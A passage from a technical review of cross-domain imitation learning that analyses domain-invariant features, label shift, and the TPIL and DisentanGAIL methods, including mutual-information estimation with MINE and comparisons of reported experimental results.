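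Experiments show the same tendency with real networks. Zhao and colleagues used gradient reversal to transfer between three sets of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. Accuracy on the target images rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. The effect was stronger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source set.

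### Overlap may be enough

Papers on domain-invariant features usually justify them with a bound by Shai Ben-David and co-authors. Under this bound, the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a measure of the distance between the domains, and the smallest total error that any one classifier can reach on both domains. Training reduces the first two terms. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath object that the third term is constant only while the features are fixed. An encoder that discards information can increase it, and the increase can't be detected without target labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also argues that when domain identity contains information about the label, adversarial alignment can reduce the distance while the third term grows.

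Johansson and colleagues illustrate the problem with points in a square, labelled 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Source points occupy the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points occupy the other two. The encoder can keep only one coordinate. Height and horizontal position are each distributed identically in the two domains, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. However, a classifier trained on horizontal position gets every target label wrong, while one trained on height gets them all right. The training objective reaches its minimum with either coordinate, so changing λ or adding more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

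They also object that equal distributions are a stricter condition than transfer needs. If the support of the source features (the set of values they can take) includes every value that occurs in the target domain, a classifier can learn what each value means from the source data, even if some values are much rarer in the source. The goal feature in the toy example meets this condition because both of its values occur in both domains, but a limit of zero on mutual information rules it out.

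Johansson and colleagues therefore propose an error bound that penalises gaps in coverage but not differences in frequency. The bound still includes a term for information lost in the encoder, which nobody can observe without target labels. This term is zero if the encoder is invertible, meaning that its input can be recovered from its output. To keep the term small, they suggest also training the features to reconstruct the input.

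One experiment tested gradient reversal on a case where ordinary training should suffice. The source set contained all ten digits, and the target set contained the same kind of images with more and more digits removed. Accuracy fell steadily as the label frequencies in the two sets became more different. Yet a new classifier, trained with target labels on the same frozen features, did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target domain. The features still contained the information needed to classify target images, but the source classifier mapped them to the wrong digits. An imitation learner can't train such a replacement because it has no expert recordings from the target domain.

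### Matching features within each label

Label shift in its strict statistical sense assumes that inputs with the same label look alike in both domains, which is plainly false for two cameras. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, move the assumption from the inputs to the features. Their condition, generalized label shift, is

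$$p_S(z\,|\,y)=p_T(z\,|\,y)\quad\text{for every label } y.$$

The features must have the same distribution in both domains among goal frames, and also among all other frames, but goal frames may be more common in one domain. This condition replaces I(z; d) = 0 with I(z; d | y) = 0. The features can then reveal no more about the domain than the label does, which is 0.196 bits in the toy example. The goal feature satisfies the condition exactly.

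If the condition holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the classifier's error on its worst source class. Without target labels, however, an algorithm can't match the features class by class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source example by p_T(y)/p_S(y) and match the weighted source features to the target features. In the toy example, the weight is 1/4 for an expert's goal frame and 5/2 for its other frames. The expert's four goal frames then count as one and its two other frames as five, which matches the learner's one goal frame and five others.

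To estimate the weights, the algorithm records which classes the classifier confuses on source images and how often it predicts each class on target images. It then solves for the class frequencies that best explain those predictions. Generalized label shift holds if the weighted distributions are equal and the features separate the classes cleanly in both domains. Equal distributions alone don't always guarantee it.

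Weighted gradient reversal beat the ordinary version on all 100 digit-classification tasks with artificially altered label frequencies, and the gains grew with the label shift. On digit sets with 70% of the examples missing from half the source classes, applying the true weights to the domain loss alone raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%. Weighting only the classification loss gave 84.5%, so the unweighted domain loss caused nearly all the lost accuracy. The estimated weights did not fully converge to the true ones, and the theory does not guarantee that they will.

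*Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a different error bound. One term in the bound measures how much the features differ between domains, and another measures how much the pairing of features with labels differs. Unless the source data are weighted, both terms can be zero only if the two domains have the same label frequencies.

### Soft penalties and a moving learner

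The main reply to these results is that imitation methods don't require domain information to be zero. Stadie and colleagues' algorithm only penalises it, so Cetin and Celiktutan call the domain confusion loss a heuristic. They set their own limit for expert and learner recordings at just under 1 bit.

With ideal classifiers, the encoder in TPIL minimises −I(z; c) + λI(z; d), leaving out constants. In the toy frames with recorded failures, encoding only the goal state gives 0.179 bits about c and a penalty of 0.048λ, so it is better than encoding nothing when λ is below 3.7. Encoding both goal and camera gives 0.382 bits but a penalty of 0.918λ, so it is worse than encoding the goal alone when λ is above 0.23. With a soft penalty, the encoder can therefore keep the goal and drop the camera for λ between 0.23 and 3.7, which is close to the range from the earlier hand-worked update.

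Label shift also changes during training because the learner's behaviour changes. The table shows the toy example from the untrained learner to one that reaches the goal as often as the expert. The last column gives the smallest possible sum of the two error rates if the features carry no domain information.

| Recordings | Goal frames, source | Goal frames, learner | Domain information in the goal feature | Unavoidable error |
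|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and untrained learner | 67% | 17% | 0.196 bits | 0.50 |
| Expert and trained learner | 67% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| With failures, untrained learner | 42% | 17% | 0.048 bits | 0.25 |
| With failures, trained learner | 42% | 67% | 0.041 bits | 0.25 |

Without recorded failures, the conflict is worst at the start of training, when the learner most needs a reward that distinguishes better frames from worse ones, and it disappears as the learner's behavior approaches the expert's. With failures in every batch, the conflict starts smaller and disappears when the learner reaches the goal in 42% of frames. It then returns, because successes are more common for the trained learner than in the mixed source recordings.

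By that stage the discriminator also has to label many of the learner's goal frames "non-expert", which makes the goal feature less useful for predicting c. The range of λ that keeps the goal and drops the camera shrinks to between 0.39 and 1. A fixed λ of 2 would have worked for the untrained learner but would now erase the goal. This supports Okumura and colleagues' suggestion to vary λ during training.

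Cetin and Celiktutan provide some direct evidence from imitation. They repeated their Reacher and pendulum experiments with tighter limits on the domain information in expert and learner recordings, then estimated how much information the features contained about the true reward. With tighter limits, the features contained less information about the reward. They attribute this to the strong dependence between the expert and domain labels, especially early in training.

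### From classification to rewards

The theorems above concern classification errors, but a reward function that makes many such errors can still train a good policy if better behaviour receives more reward on average than worse behaviour. A low error rate does not guarantee a good policy, because training pushes the policy towards frames whose reward is too high, and these may have been rare in the data used to measure the error.

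The bound of Zhao and colleagues also depends on the choice of label Y. If Y is the expert label, the error in the bound includes cases where the discriminator mistakes a successful learner for the expert, even though imitation depends on that mistake. The bound describes harm to imitation only if Y is task progress, which nobody trains the discriminator to predict.

Even without labels, if z has the same distribution in both domains, so does every quantity computed from z, including a reward based on single frames. The learner's average reward then equals the average over the source recordings, however well or badly the learner behaves. Within one round, some frames can still receive higher rewards than others, so the policy may improve. But once the encoder has made the distributions match again, the average reward no longer reflects that improvement, and if the goal occurs more often in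 one domain than in the other, some frames must be rewarded wrongly.

Generalized label shift better describes what a reward needs, but its weighting method is harder to apply to imitation. The method relies on labelled source data, and in imitation task progress has no label in either domain. Progress is also often continuous, like the distance from fingertip to dot. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends part of the theory to continuous labels, but *A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation* (2025), on predicting where a person is looking, notes that the usual class-by-class methods are infeasible for such labels.

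*Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) aims to preserve the difference in label frequencies between domains, so it matches features only under the same condition. For unlabelled target images, a second predictor predicts the condition, and its mistakes affect the matching. Some imitation methods similarly align features only between frames that show the same state. A simpler option is to match features only on recordings where progress should be about equally common in both domains, such as recordings of random behaviour.

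## DisentanGAIL: two limits on mutual information

Cetin and Celiktutan require features to be nearly domain-free only on such recordings of random behaviour, and set a much looser limit on recordings of the expert and the learner. Their method, Disentangling Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (DisentanGAIL), alternates between training the discriminator and the policy, as GAIL does. To train the encoder, TPIL uses a domain classifier with a fixed weight λ, whereas DisentanGAIL estimates how much information z contains about the domain and uses the estimates to adjust the weights of two penalties.

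### A noisy encoder and four frames

The encoder turns each image into a Gaussian distribution over feature vectors, and z is a random draw from that distribution. The noise lets the encoder keep only part of the information in a feature. If a feature has a mean of +1 for the first camera and −1 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1, the best guess of the camera from one draw is wrong 16% of the time, and the feature contains 0.49 bits about the domain. With means of +0.05 and −0.05, it contains only about 0.002 bits. Without noise, even that small difference would identify the camera every time, so the feature would contain a full bit.

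The reward discriminator receives the features of four consecutive frames, instead of the two in TPIL. Training requires the expert's demonstrations, the learner's own attempts and prior data from both domains.

### Estimating mutual information with a network

The mutual information between z and the domain label d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of pairs (z, d). In the first, each feature vector has its true label. In the second, each has a label picked at random from the data, so any connection between the two is lost. A theorem of Donsker and Varadhan turns this divergence into a maximisation:

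$$I(z;d)=\sup_T\ \mathbb{E}_{p(z,d)}[T(z,d)]-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{p(z)p(d)}\big[e^{T(z,d)}\big].$$

T can be any function that assigns a number to a pair, if both averages are finite. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, proposed using a neural network for T, which they call the statistics network. Their estimator is called MINE. Each training step takes a batch of true pairs, makes false pairs by shuffling the labels, and changes the network's weights to increase the difference between the two terms.

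The earlier on/off feature agrees with the camera in 90% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled pairs. The table shows the formula's value for this feature under four choices of T, using natural logarithms.

| T for an agreeing pair | T for a disagreeing pair | Estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.196 |
| 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.275 |

The third row is the optimum, where T is the logarithm of the ratio between a pair's frequency among the true pairs and its frequency among the shuffled ones: ln(0.9/0.5) for agreement and ln(0.1/0.5) for disagreement. The result of 0.368 nats equals the 0.53 bits found earlier. The result is lower when T's values are too close to zero or too far from it. Apart from sampling error, MINE therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

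Small batches also bias the gradient, because the second term is the logarithm of an average. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias by replacing the batch average in the gradient's denominator with a moving average over recent batches, which improved their results throughout.

MINE is useful for pairs of continuous variables whose entropies nobody knows. The domain label is a much simpler variable, and for it an ordinary domain classifier does at least as well. Any statistics network can be converted into a domain classifier by setting Q(d|z) proportional to p(d)e^{T(z,d)}. The classifier's bound from the section on TPIL, H(d) − L_D, then becomes

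$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z,d)}[T(z,d)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\Big[\log\sum_{d'}p(d')\,e^{T(z,d')}\Big].$$

This formula differs from MINE only in averaging logarithms over z, while MINE takes the logarithm of the average. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the classifier's bound is never lower than MINE's. Both are lower bounds, so the higher one is closer to the true mutual information. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, list the classifier's bound alongside MINE under the names of Barber and Agakov. The classifier's bound requires the frequencies of one variable, which are known for the domain label. DisentanGAIL's choice of estimator therefore does not make it more sensitive to domain information than TPIL, given equally capable networks. DisentanGAIL differs mainly in its limits and the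 data to which they apply.

### Why the two limits differ

With F for the encoder and D for the reward discriminator, the problem that Cetin and Celiktutan set is

$$\min_{F,\,D}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(D(z_t,z_{t+1},z_{t+2},z_{t+3}),\,c\big)$$

subject to two conditions:

- I(z; d) is less than 1 bit on expert and learner recordings.
- I(z; d) is close to zero on prior data.

On expert and learner recordings, c equals d, so a limit of zero would rule out any feature that helps to recognise the expert. Features that contain a full bit of information about the domain identify it every time, and the reward becomes flat. The first limit is meant to exclude only such features.

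The second limit rests on the assumption that task progress has the same distribution in both domains when behaviour is random. If it does, a feature that records only progress contains no information about the domain in recordings of random behaviour. Any domain information in z for these recordings must come from something else, such as the camera, the background or the shape of the arm, and the encoder can remove all of it without losing the goal feature.

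This assumption is safe when the domains differ only in camera angle, because the same random actions move the arm in the same way. It is less safe when the bodies differ. Suppose that random motion leaves a short arm's fingertip on the dot in 2% of frames and a longer arm's in 6%. A feature that records only whether the fingertip is on the dot then contains 0.008 bits about the domain, which exceeds the limit of 0.001 that Cetin and Celiktutan use for prior data. If the frequencies were 2% and 3%, the feature would contain 0.0007 bits and satisfy the limit.

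### Two penalties with changing weights

DisentanGAIL enforces the limits through penalties on the encoder. Write Î₁ for the estimated domain information in expert and learner frames, and Î₂ for the estimate on prior data. The loss for the encoder and reward discriminator is then, in effect,

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(D(z_t,\dots,z_{t+3}),\,c\big)+\beta\,\hat I_1+\lambda\,(\hat I_2-0.001).$$

In each episode, the learner acts in its environment and adds its frames to the learner recordings. The algorithm uses batches of 128 to train the statistics network to raise the estimates, the encoder and reward discriminator to lower the loss, and the policy to collect more reward. The encoder and statistics network are thus trained against each other, like the encoder and domain classifier in TPIL. The algorithm also changes β and λ once per episode.

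The algorithm multiplies the weight β by 1.5 if the estimate exceeds 0.99 and divides β by 1.5 if the estimate is lower. The paper gives no starting value for β, so the following example starts from 1 and uses invented estimates in bits.

| Episode | Estimate Î₁ | β during the episode | β afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
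| 4 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

This adaptive penalty continues to affect the encoder after the estimate falls below 0.99, whereas a strict constraint would not. In episode 4, the estimate is well under the limit, but the loss still increases by 1.5 for every bit of domain information. The penalty fades only because β shrinks, and it takes about 17 consecutive episodes below the limit to reduce β by a factor of 1,000.

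While the penalty is active, it closely resembles TPIL's domain confusion loss with a weight of β, since both lower an estimate of the same quantity. The value 0.99 determines when the weight rises and falls, but not the point at which the penalty stops affecting the encoder. Okumura and colleagues had suggested varying this weight during training. The rule is one way to do so, although it responds to the amount of domain information rather than the quality of the reward.

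The weight λ on the prior data is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for turning a constraint into a penalty. In the usual form of this dual method, the update is

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat I_2-0.001)\big),$$

where α is a step size. The next example takes α = 10 and starts λ at zero. Both values are again only illustrations.

| Episode | Estimate Î₂ | Change in λ | λ afterwards |
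|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.301 | +3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.101 | +1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.021 | +0.20 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 0.000 | −0.01 | 4.19 |

Unlike β, λ changes in proportion to the violation and stays high once the estimate reaches the limit. This suits a limit that must hold throughout training, since the camera information would return if the penalty disappeared. But λ rises much faster than it falls. True mutual information is never negative, so λ can drop by only about 0.01 per episode in this example, and undoing the increase from the first episode would take 300 episodes. If random motion reaches the dot more often with one arm than the other, λ keeps growing until the encoder weakens the goal feature enough to meet the limit.

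A short calculation shows how the two penalties divide the work. Suppose that the reward discriminator is ideal and judges single frames. Its loss on expert and learner frames is then H(c) − I(z; c), and since c equals d there, the first two terms of the total loss add up to

$$H(d)-(1-\beta)\,I(z;d).$$

The encoder lowers this sum by recording more about the domain when β is below 1 and less when β is above 1. In either case, the sum does not distinguish information about progress from information about the camera. TPIL has the same problem when it lacks recordings of failures in the source domain.

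The prior data make it possible to distinguish the goal feature from the camera feature. In the earlier toy example, the goal feature contained 0.196 bits about the domain on expert and learner frames, and the camera feature contained a full bit. On prior data, the camera feature still contains a full bit, but the goal feature contains nothing about the domain if the assumption holds. So when β is below 1, the encoder does better by keeping the goal feature and dropping the camera feature if λ is larger than 0.804(1 − β), which is about 0.40 when β is 0.5. Once the encoder has dropped the camera feature, Î₁ is far below 0.99 and β declines towards zero, so the second penalty provides nearly all of the remaining constraint on domain information.

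### Is the first limit in bits or nats?

A feature can contain at most 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, of information about a balanced binary label. A limit of 0.99 is therefore just below the maximum if the estimate is in bits, but above it, and so no limit at all, if the estimate is in nats. Cetin and Celiktutan refer to 1 bit in their text, but their formula for the estimate contains log and e^T, and they don't state the base of the logarithm or mention a conversion.

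Because the formula uses e^T, it works only with natural logarithms, which give an estimate in nats. Switching to a base 2 logarithm doesn't convert the estimate to bits. If T were −10 for every pair, the first term would be −10 and the second would add 14.4, giving an estimate of 4.4 regardless of the features, and a lower T would give an even higher estimate. Getting an estimate in bits requires either dividing the estimate in nats by 0.693 or using 2^T with a base 2 logarithm. The README that Cetin and Celiktutan published with their code doesn't mention a unit either, so the question remains open.

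If the estimates are in nats, the first limit is practically never reached. Sampling error can push an estimate above 0.693. For features that identify the camera perfectly, the optimal T gives an estimate of −ln f, where f is the proportion of shuffled pairs in which the label happens to be correct. Exceeding 0.99 requires f to be below 37%, when 50% is expected, and in batches of 128 this happens about once in 500. The algorithm would therefore divide β by 1.5 after almost every episode, and a β of 1 would be down to 0.017 after ten. (The tighter limits in the paper's appendix begin at 0.75, which is also out of reach in nats.)

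If the estimates are in bits, the limit can take effect, but it is still very loose. It allows features to contain 0.99 bits about the domain, which is enough for a classifier to identify the camera with an error of only 0.09%. The useless discriminator from the running example, which outputs 0.999 for everything from the first camera and 0.001 for everything from the second, needs even less information. An on/off feature that indicates the wrong camera in 0.1% of frames supports exactly these outputs and contains 0.989 bits.

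So satisfying the first limit doesn't ensure a useful reward in either unit. The unit matters most early in training, when the features may still identify the camera almost perfectly. In bits, β would rise in response. In nats, β would fall from the start, so removing camera information from the features would depend almost entirely on the limit on prior data.

### Domain information that the estimate misses

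Limiting mutual information requires an upper bound on it, but MINE, like TPIL's domain classifier, gives a lower bound. The encoder can therefore reduce the penalty either by removing domain information or by storing it in a form that the statistics network doesn't detect. Cetin and Celiktutan call the second outcome "domain information disguising".

For example, suppose one feature is +1 when the elbow bends to the left and −1 when it bends to the right, and both directions are equally common with either camera. A second feature equals the first for frames from the first camera and its negative for frames from the second. Each feature alone is +1 half the time in both domains, so it contains no domain information. But their product is always +1 for the first camera and −1 for the second, so together they contain a full bit of domain information.

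A statistics network that only adds up weighted features gives an estimate of zero here, while a reward discriminator with hidden layers can compute the product and use it to identify the camera. Real statistics networks also have hidden layers and would detect this pattern, but they can miss more complicated ones, or detect them late, because the encoder's features change while the statistics network is training.

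Cetin and Celiktutan use two countermeasures. The first is to train two statistics networks and use the larger of their estimates, including when updating β and λ. The encoder then cannot lower the penalty by exploiting a weakness of just one network. Apart from sampling error, the larger of two lower bounds is still a lower bound and at least as close to the true value as either one. With noisy estimates, however, picking the larger also introduces an upward bias, which can lead to removing too much information.

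The second countermeasure is spectral normalisation of the discriminator. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Dividing the matrix by this number ensures that the layer can't magnify differences between its inputs. If every layer from z to the discriminator's output is normalised this way, and the activation functions don't magnify differences either, the log-odds of the output, log D − log(1 − D), can change by no more than the distance between two inputs. Moving D from 0.001 to 0.999 changes the log-odds by 13.8, so the features for the two cameras would have to be at least 13.8 apart over the four frames together, for example 6.9 apart in each. The discriminator therefore can't make a confident decision from a tiny difference, and a statistics network is more likely to detect the large difference that such a decision requires.

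Experiments on text suggest that disguising is a real risk and that a second network may not prevent it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while using gradient reversal to remove information about the author's race, with dialect as a proxy. Both race categories were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the data, the classifier that the encoder had trained against was right 49.0% of the time. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the frozen encoder's features, reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% in a further test on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the figure was 64.5%.

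These percentages are close to chance but high compared with what DisentanGAIL's second limit, 0.001 bits, would allow. An on/off feature at that limit would allow the domain to be predicted with an accuracy of about 52%. An accuracy of 56.0% implies at least 0.010 bits of information about the attribute, and 59.7% implies at least 0.027 bits, so gradient reversal left in at least 10 to 27 times as much information as the limit permits.

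Elazar and Goldberg also trained the encoder against several classifiers at once. With two, the new classifier's accuracy was 57.4%, slightly worse than with one, and with five it was 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn the sentiment task. Larger classifiers didn't help on this pair of tasks, though they did on some others, and no setting removed the attribute completely. Their setup differs from DisentanGAIL's: it adds the classifiers' losses instead of taking the larger estimate, and it uses tweets instead of images of a robot arm. Still, the result shows that an estimate from networks used in training is weak evidence that information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

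### How accurate the estimates can be

Sampling also limits how well any method can estimate mutual information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, trace the difficulty in MINE to the average of e^T over shuffled pairs. A few extremely rare pairs with a high T can dominate this average yet be missing from the sample. An event with a probability of 1/N fails to appear in N samples at least a quarter of the time. Any high-confidence lower bound must allow for such unseen events, so a bound based on MINE's formula cannot exceed ln N.

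McAllester and Stratos then prove that any estimator that guarantees a lower bound with 99% confidence for every distribution will return at most 2 ln N + 5 in almost all cases. This contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper about how many samples MINE needs. They trace the discrepancy to a misapplied inequality and conclude that the theorem's bound should grow exponentially with T's largest possible value.

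These ceilings are harmless for the domain label. With 128 samples, ln N is 4.85 nats and 2 ln N + 5 is 14.7 nats, while mutual information with a binary label can't exceed 0.693 nats. The theorems mainly affect uses of MINE in which both variables have high entropy, such as pairs of images or sentences.

McAllester and Stratos propose estimating each entropy separately with a cross-entropy loss and subtracting one from the other. This gives no guaranteed bound in either direction, but it was much more accurate in their tests. On artificial data with a true mutual information of 106.29 nats, using batches of 128, MINE gave 34.56 and the difference of entropies gave 104.18. For the domain label, one entropy is already known and a domain classifier's loss estimates the other, so the proposal reduces to H(d) − L_D, which TPIL's domain classifier also provides.

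Song and Ermon showed that, for large samples, MINE's estimates have a variance of at least about (e^I − 1)/n even with the best possible T, where I is the true information in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. At 10 nats and n = 128, the standard deviation is at least 13 nats, which makes the estimate meaningless. At 0.693 nats, it is about 0.09 nats. They also tested whether estimators obey basic rules, for example that two independent copies of the same data contain twice the information. None of the estimators passed all the tests on images, but those of MINE's type failed mainly when the information was high.

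Noise is still a problem for the limit on prior data because the limit is so small. A classifier with no information about the domain is right in half of all frames on average, but its accuracy in a batch of 128 varies with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. One batch is therefore too small to distinguish 50% from the 52% that corresponds to 0.001 bits. Averaging over many batches reduces this noise, but it doesn't help if the statistics networks have memorised a small set of prior recordings. The estimate then stays above the limit, and λ keeps rising even when the features contain no domain information.

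### Four frames reveal more than one

Both limits apply to the features of a single frame, but the reward discriminator receives four. The following calculation, which is not a finding of Cetin and Celiktutan, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each frame's features indicate the domain with an error rate of 11%. They then contain 0.5 bits about it, far below the first limit. If the errors in the four frames are independent, a majority vote, with ties settled by a coin toss, is wrong with probability

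$$0.11^4+4(0.11^3)(0.89)+\tfrac12\cdot 6(0.11^2)(0.89^2)\approx 0.034.$$

The error falls from 11% to about 3.4%, and the four frames together contain 0.90 bits.

The vote helps less with errors that come from the images, because consecutive frames look very similar and these errors will often repeat. It helps more with errors from the encoder's noise, provided that each frame has its own random draw. For the Gaussian feature with means of +1 and −1, averaging four draws lowers the error from 16% to 2.3% and raises the domain information from 0.49 to 0.91 bits. The noise therefore hides the domain much less effectively from a discriminator that combines four frames than from one that sees a single frame.

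This accumulation matters little for the limit on prior data. If the features of different frames are independent once the domain is known, four frames carry at most four times as much information about the domain as one, or 0.004 bits. Movement clues, such as the speed of a longer arm, are a bigger concern, as they are with TPIL's pairs of frames. Four frames in sequence may identify the domain almost perfectly even when single frames reveal nothing about it, and neither penalty increases when this happens.

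If the statistics networks received all four features, the limits would cover these clues. But random motion in the prior data would then also have to bring the fingertip towards the dot at the same speed in both domains.

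## The same imitator trained with each loss

Cetin and Celiktutan also trained a version of DisentanGAIL in which the domain confusion loss replaced the two limits on mutual information. The architecture stayed the same, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of the loss much more clearly than comparing DisentanGAIL with TPIL as published. Another version had no regularisation, so nothing discouraged the features from carrying domain information. They also used the original TPIL as a baseline.

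The experiments cover six groups of simulated tasks, which involve balancing, moving objects with an arm, and locomotion. Cetin and Celiktutan ran each method five times and scaled the results so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

A run's score is the best result it has reached so far, which favours unstable methods. Suppose two learners both average 0.5 over 20 independent evaluations, with normally distributed results. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the best of the 20 will be about 0.59 on average. If it is 0.2, the best will be about 0.87. A learner that succeeds briefly and then collapses also keeps its peak score, though in practice nobody could identify that peak without the true reward.

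### Results with a new body and a new appearance

The hardest versions of Reacher and Inverted Pendulum change both the body and the appearance between domains.

| Method | Reacher | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on mutual information | 0.860 | 0.918 |
| Domain confusion loss, same architecture | 0.523 | 0.786 |
| No regularisation, same architecture | 0.186 | 0.682 |
| Original TPIL | 0.235 | 0.254 |

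Both losses helped on both tasks, and the mutual-information constraints helped more. The unregularised imitator scored 0.802 lower on Reacher and 0.336 lower on the pendulum than it did with identical domains. The confusion loss recovered 42% of that drop on Reacher and 31% on the pendulum, while the mutual-information constraints recovered 84% and 70%.

The other four groups are harder. In one of them, Striker, a robot arm has to hit a ball towards a goal. The imitator scored 0.921 there when trained with the mutual-information constraints and 0.554 with the confusion loss.

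A large gap on a hard task fits the earlier argument about label shift. If the learner in the twelve-frame example never reached the goal, the goal feature would contain 0.459 bits about the domain instead of 0.196, and a loss that penalises all domain information would penalise that feature more. But the gap on Reacher (0.337) is nearly as large as the one on Striker (0.367), so difficulty can't fully explain the gaps.

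Five runs are enough to establish the larger gaps but not the smaller ones. If, for illustration, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.063. The gaps on Reacher and Striker would then be more than five standard errors, while the pendulum's gap of 0.132 would be about two.

### How much the architecture contributes

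The confusion loss did far better inside DisentanGAIL than in the original TPIL, though the idea behind the loss is the same. The scores give a rough breakdown of the contributions, as follows.

| Change | Reacher | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| From original TPIL to the confusion loss in DisentanGAIL's architecture | +0.288 | +0.532 |
| From no regularisation to the confusion loss | +0.337 | +0.104 |
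| From the confusion loss to the limits | +0.337 | +0.132 |

On the pendulum, DisentanGAIL beat the original TPIL by 0.664, but only a fifth of that lead remains when the confusion loss is used with DisentanGAIL's architecture. Even the version with no protection against domain information beat TPIL on the pendulum, 0.682 to 0.254. On Reacher, a little over half of DisentanGAIL's lead remains when the architectures match.

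The first row of the table differs from the others in several ways whose effects these scores can't separate. TPIL has a very small encoder and judges two frames instead of four. Its policy optimiser learns only from recordings that the current policy has just made, which is a handicap if practice is limited. TPIL's low pendulum score doesn't contradict the success that Stadie and colleagues reported, because they changed only the pole's colour.

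The same caution applies to any comparison between a new method and the published versions of older ones. Choi and colleagues, for instance, compare their method with TPIL and DisentanGAIL. A lead over TPIL may come more from a better learner than from a better way of removing domain information.

### How much the prior data contribute

Without prior data, DisentanGAIL has only the loose limit on expert and learner frames. Cetin and Celiktutan tested this reduced version on Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and Pusher, where an arm pushes an object to a target.

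The loose limit on its own scored 0.622 on Hopper, against 0.619 for the confusion loss, and 0.677 on Pusher, against 0.747. The Hopper difference is negligible, and the Pusher difference would be about one standard error under the assumption above. These results therefore don't show that the loose limit alone is better than the confusion loss.

This is roughly what the earlier calculation with ideal classifiers predicts, since only the prior data let the encoder distinguish the goal from the camera.

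The comparison is not quite even, however, because the confusion loss had the prior data and the reduced version did not. The reduced version roughly matched the confusion loss on Hopper, but that result doesn't show how the two would compare with equal data. The full method and the confusion loss both had the prior data but used it differently, so the extra data alone can't explain the full method's lead on other tasks.

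If the estimates are in nats, the loose limit would have almost no effect. The reduced version would then be close to an imitator with no regularisation, and its tie with the confusion loss on Hopper would suggest that the confusion loss achieved very little there.

### What happens when the first limit is strict

The clearest evidence for keeping the first limit loose comes from an experiment in which Cetin and Celiktutan lowered it in steps from its usual 0.99 and changed nothing else. With the limit at 0.01, the score fell from 0.860 to 0.576 on Reacher and from 0.918 to 0.630 on the pendulum.

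The strict version of DisentanGAIL kept the estimator, the prior data and the architecture, but almost all of the advantage over the confusion loss disappeared. On Reacher it scored 0.576, slightly above the confusion loss at 0.523. On the pendulum it scored 0.630, well below the confusion loss at 0.786 and no better than the version without regularisation at 0.682. So DisentanGAIL's lead depends on tolerating domain information in the recordings where that information is tied to task progress, rather than on estimating mutual information with a statistics network.

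The rule for changing the penalty's weight β explains why a strict limit does so much damage. While the expert is much better than the learner, almost any feature that records progress contains more than 0.01 bits about the domain, and the goal feature in the twelve-frame example contains about twenty times that. If the encoder kept such a feature for ten episodes, β would grow by half each episode, reaching 58 times its starting value. Well before then, the encoder would do better by discarding the feature. This fits the loss of reward information that Cetin and Celiktutan measured under tighter limits.

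This result doesn't depend on whether the estimates are in bits or nats, because a limit of 0.01 is far below the maximum in both and the penalty takes effect. If they are in nats, the usual setting hardly constrains expert and learner frames, so the experiment compares a strict limit with almost no limit. That would strengthen the case for restricting domain information only in the prior data.

Okumura and colleagues found that the best weight for the confusion loss differed from task to task, whereas DisentanGAIL adjusts its loss weights during training. Some of DisentanGAIL's lead may therefore come from avoiding a badly chosen weight, and a confusion loss with a weight that adapts to the task might reduce that lead.

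### Removing the protection against disguised information

Cetin and Celiktutan also removed the two countermeasures against domain information disguising, the second statistics network and spectral normalisation. The score fell by 0.097 to 0.763 on Reacher and by 0.168 to 0.750 on the pendulum. The mutual-information constraints still beat the confusion loss comfortably on Reacher but scored slightly below it on the pendulum, so their lead on the pendulum depends on the countermeasures.

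The drop is consistent with disguising, but spectral normalisation also stabilises adversarial training in general, so removing it could lower the scores even if the encoder had hidden no domain information. A more direct test would be to train a new domain classifier on the frozen features, as Elazar and Goldberg did, and check whether it predicts the domain more accurately when the encoder was trained without the countermeasures.

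## Limiting information without domain labels

TPIL and DisentanGAIL need a domain label for every frame and a second network to estimate how much the features reveal about that label. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) proposed limiting I(o; z), the total information the features retain about the observation, which can be done without either. They designed this limit for a general problem in adversarial training, where a discriminator that becomes too accurate gives the learner almost no signal, even when expert and learner share a body and a camera.

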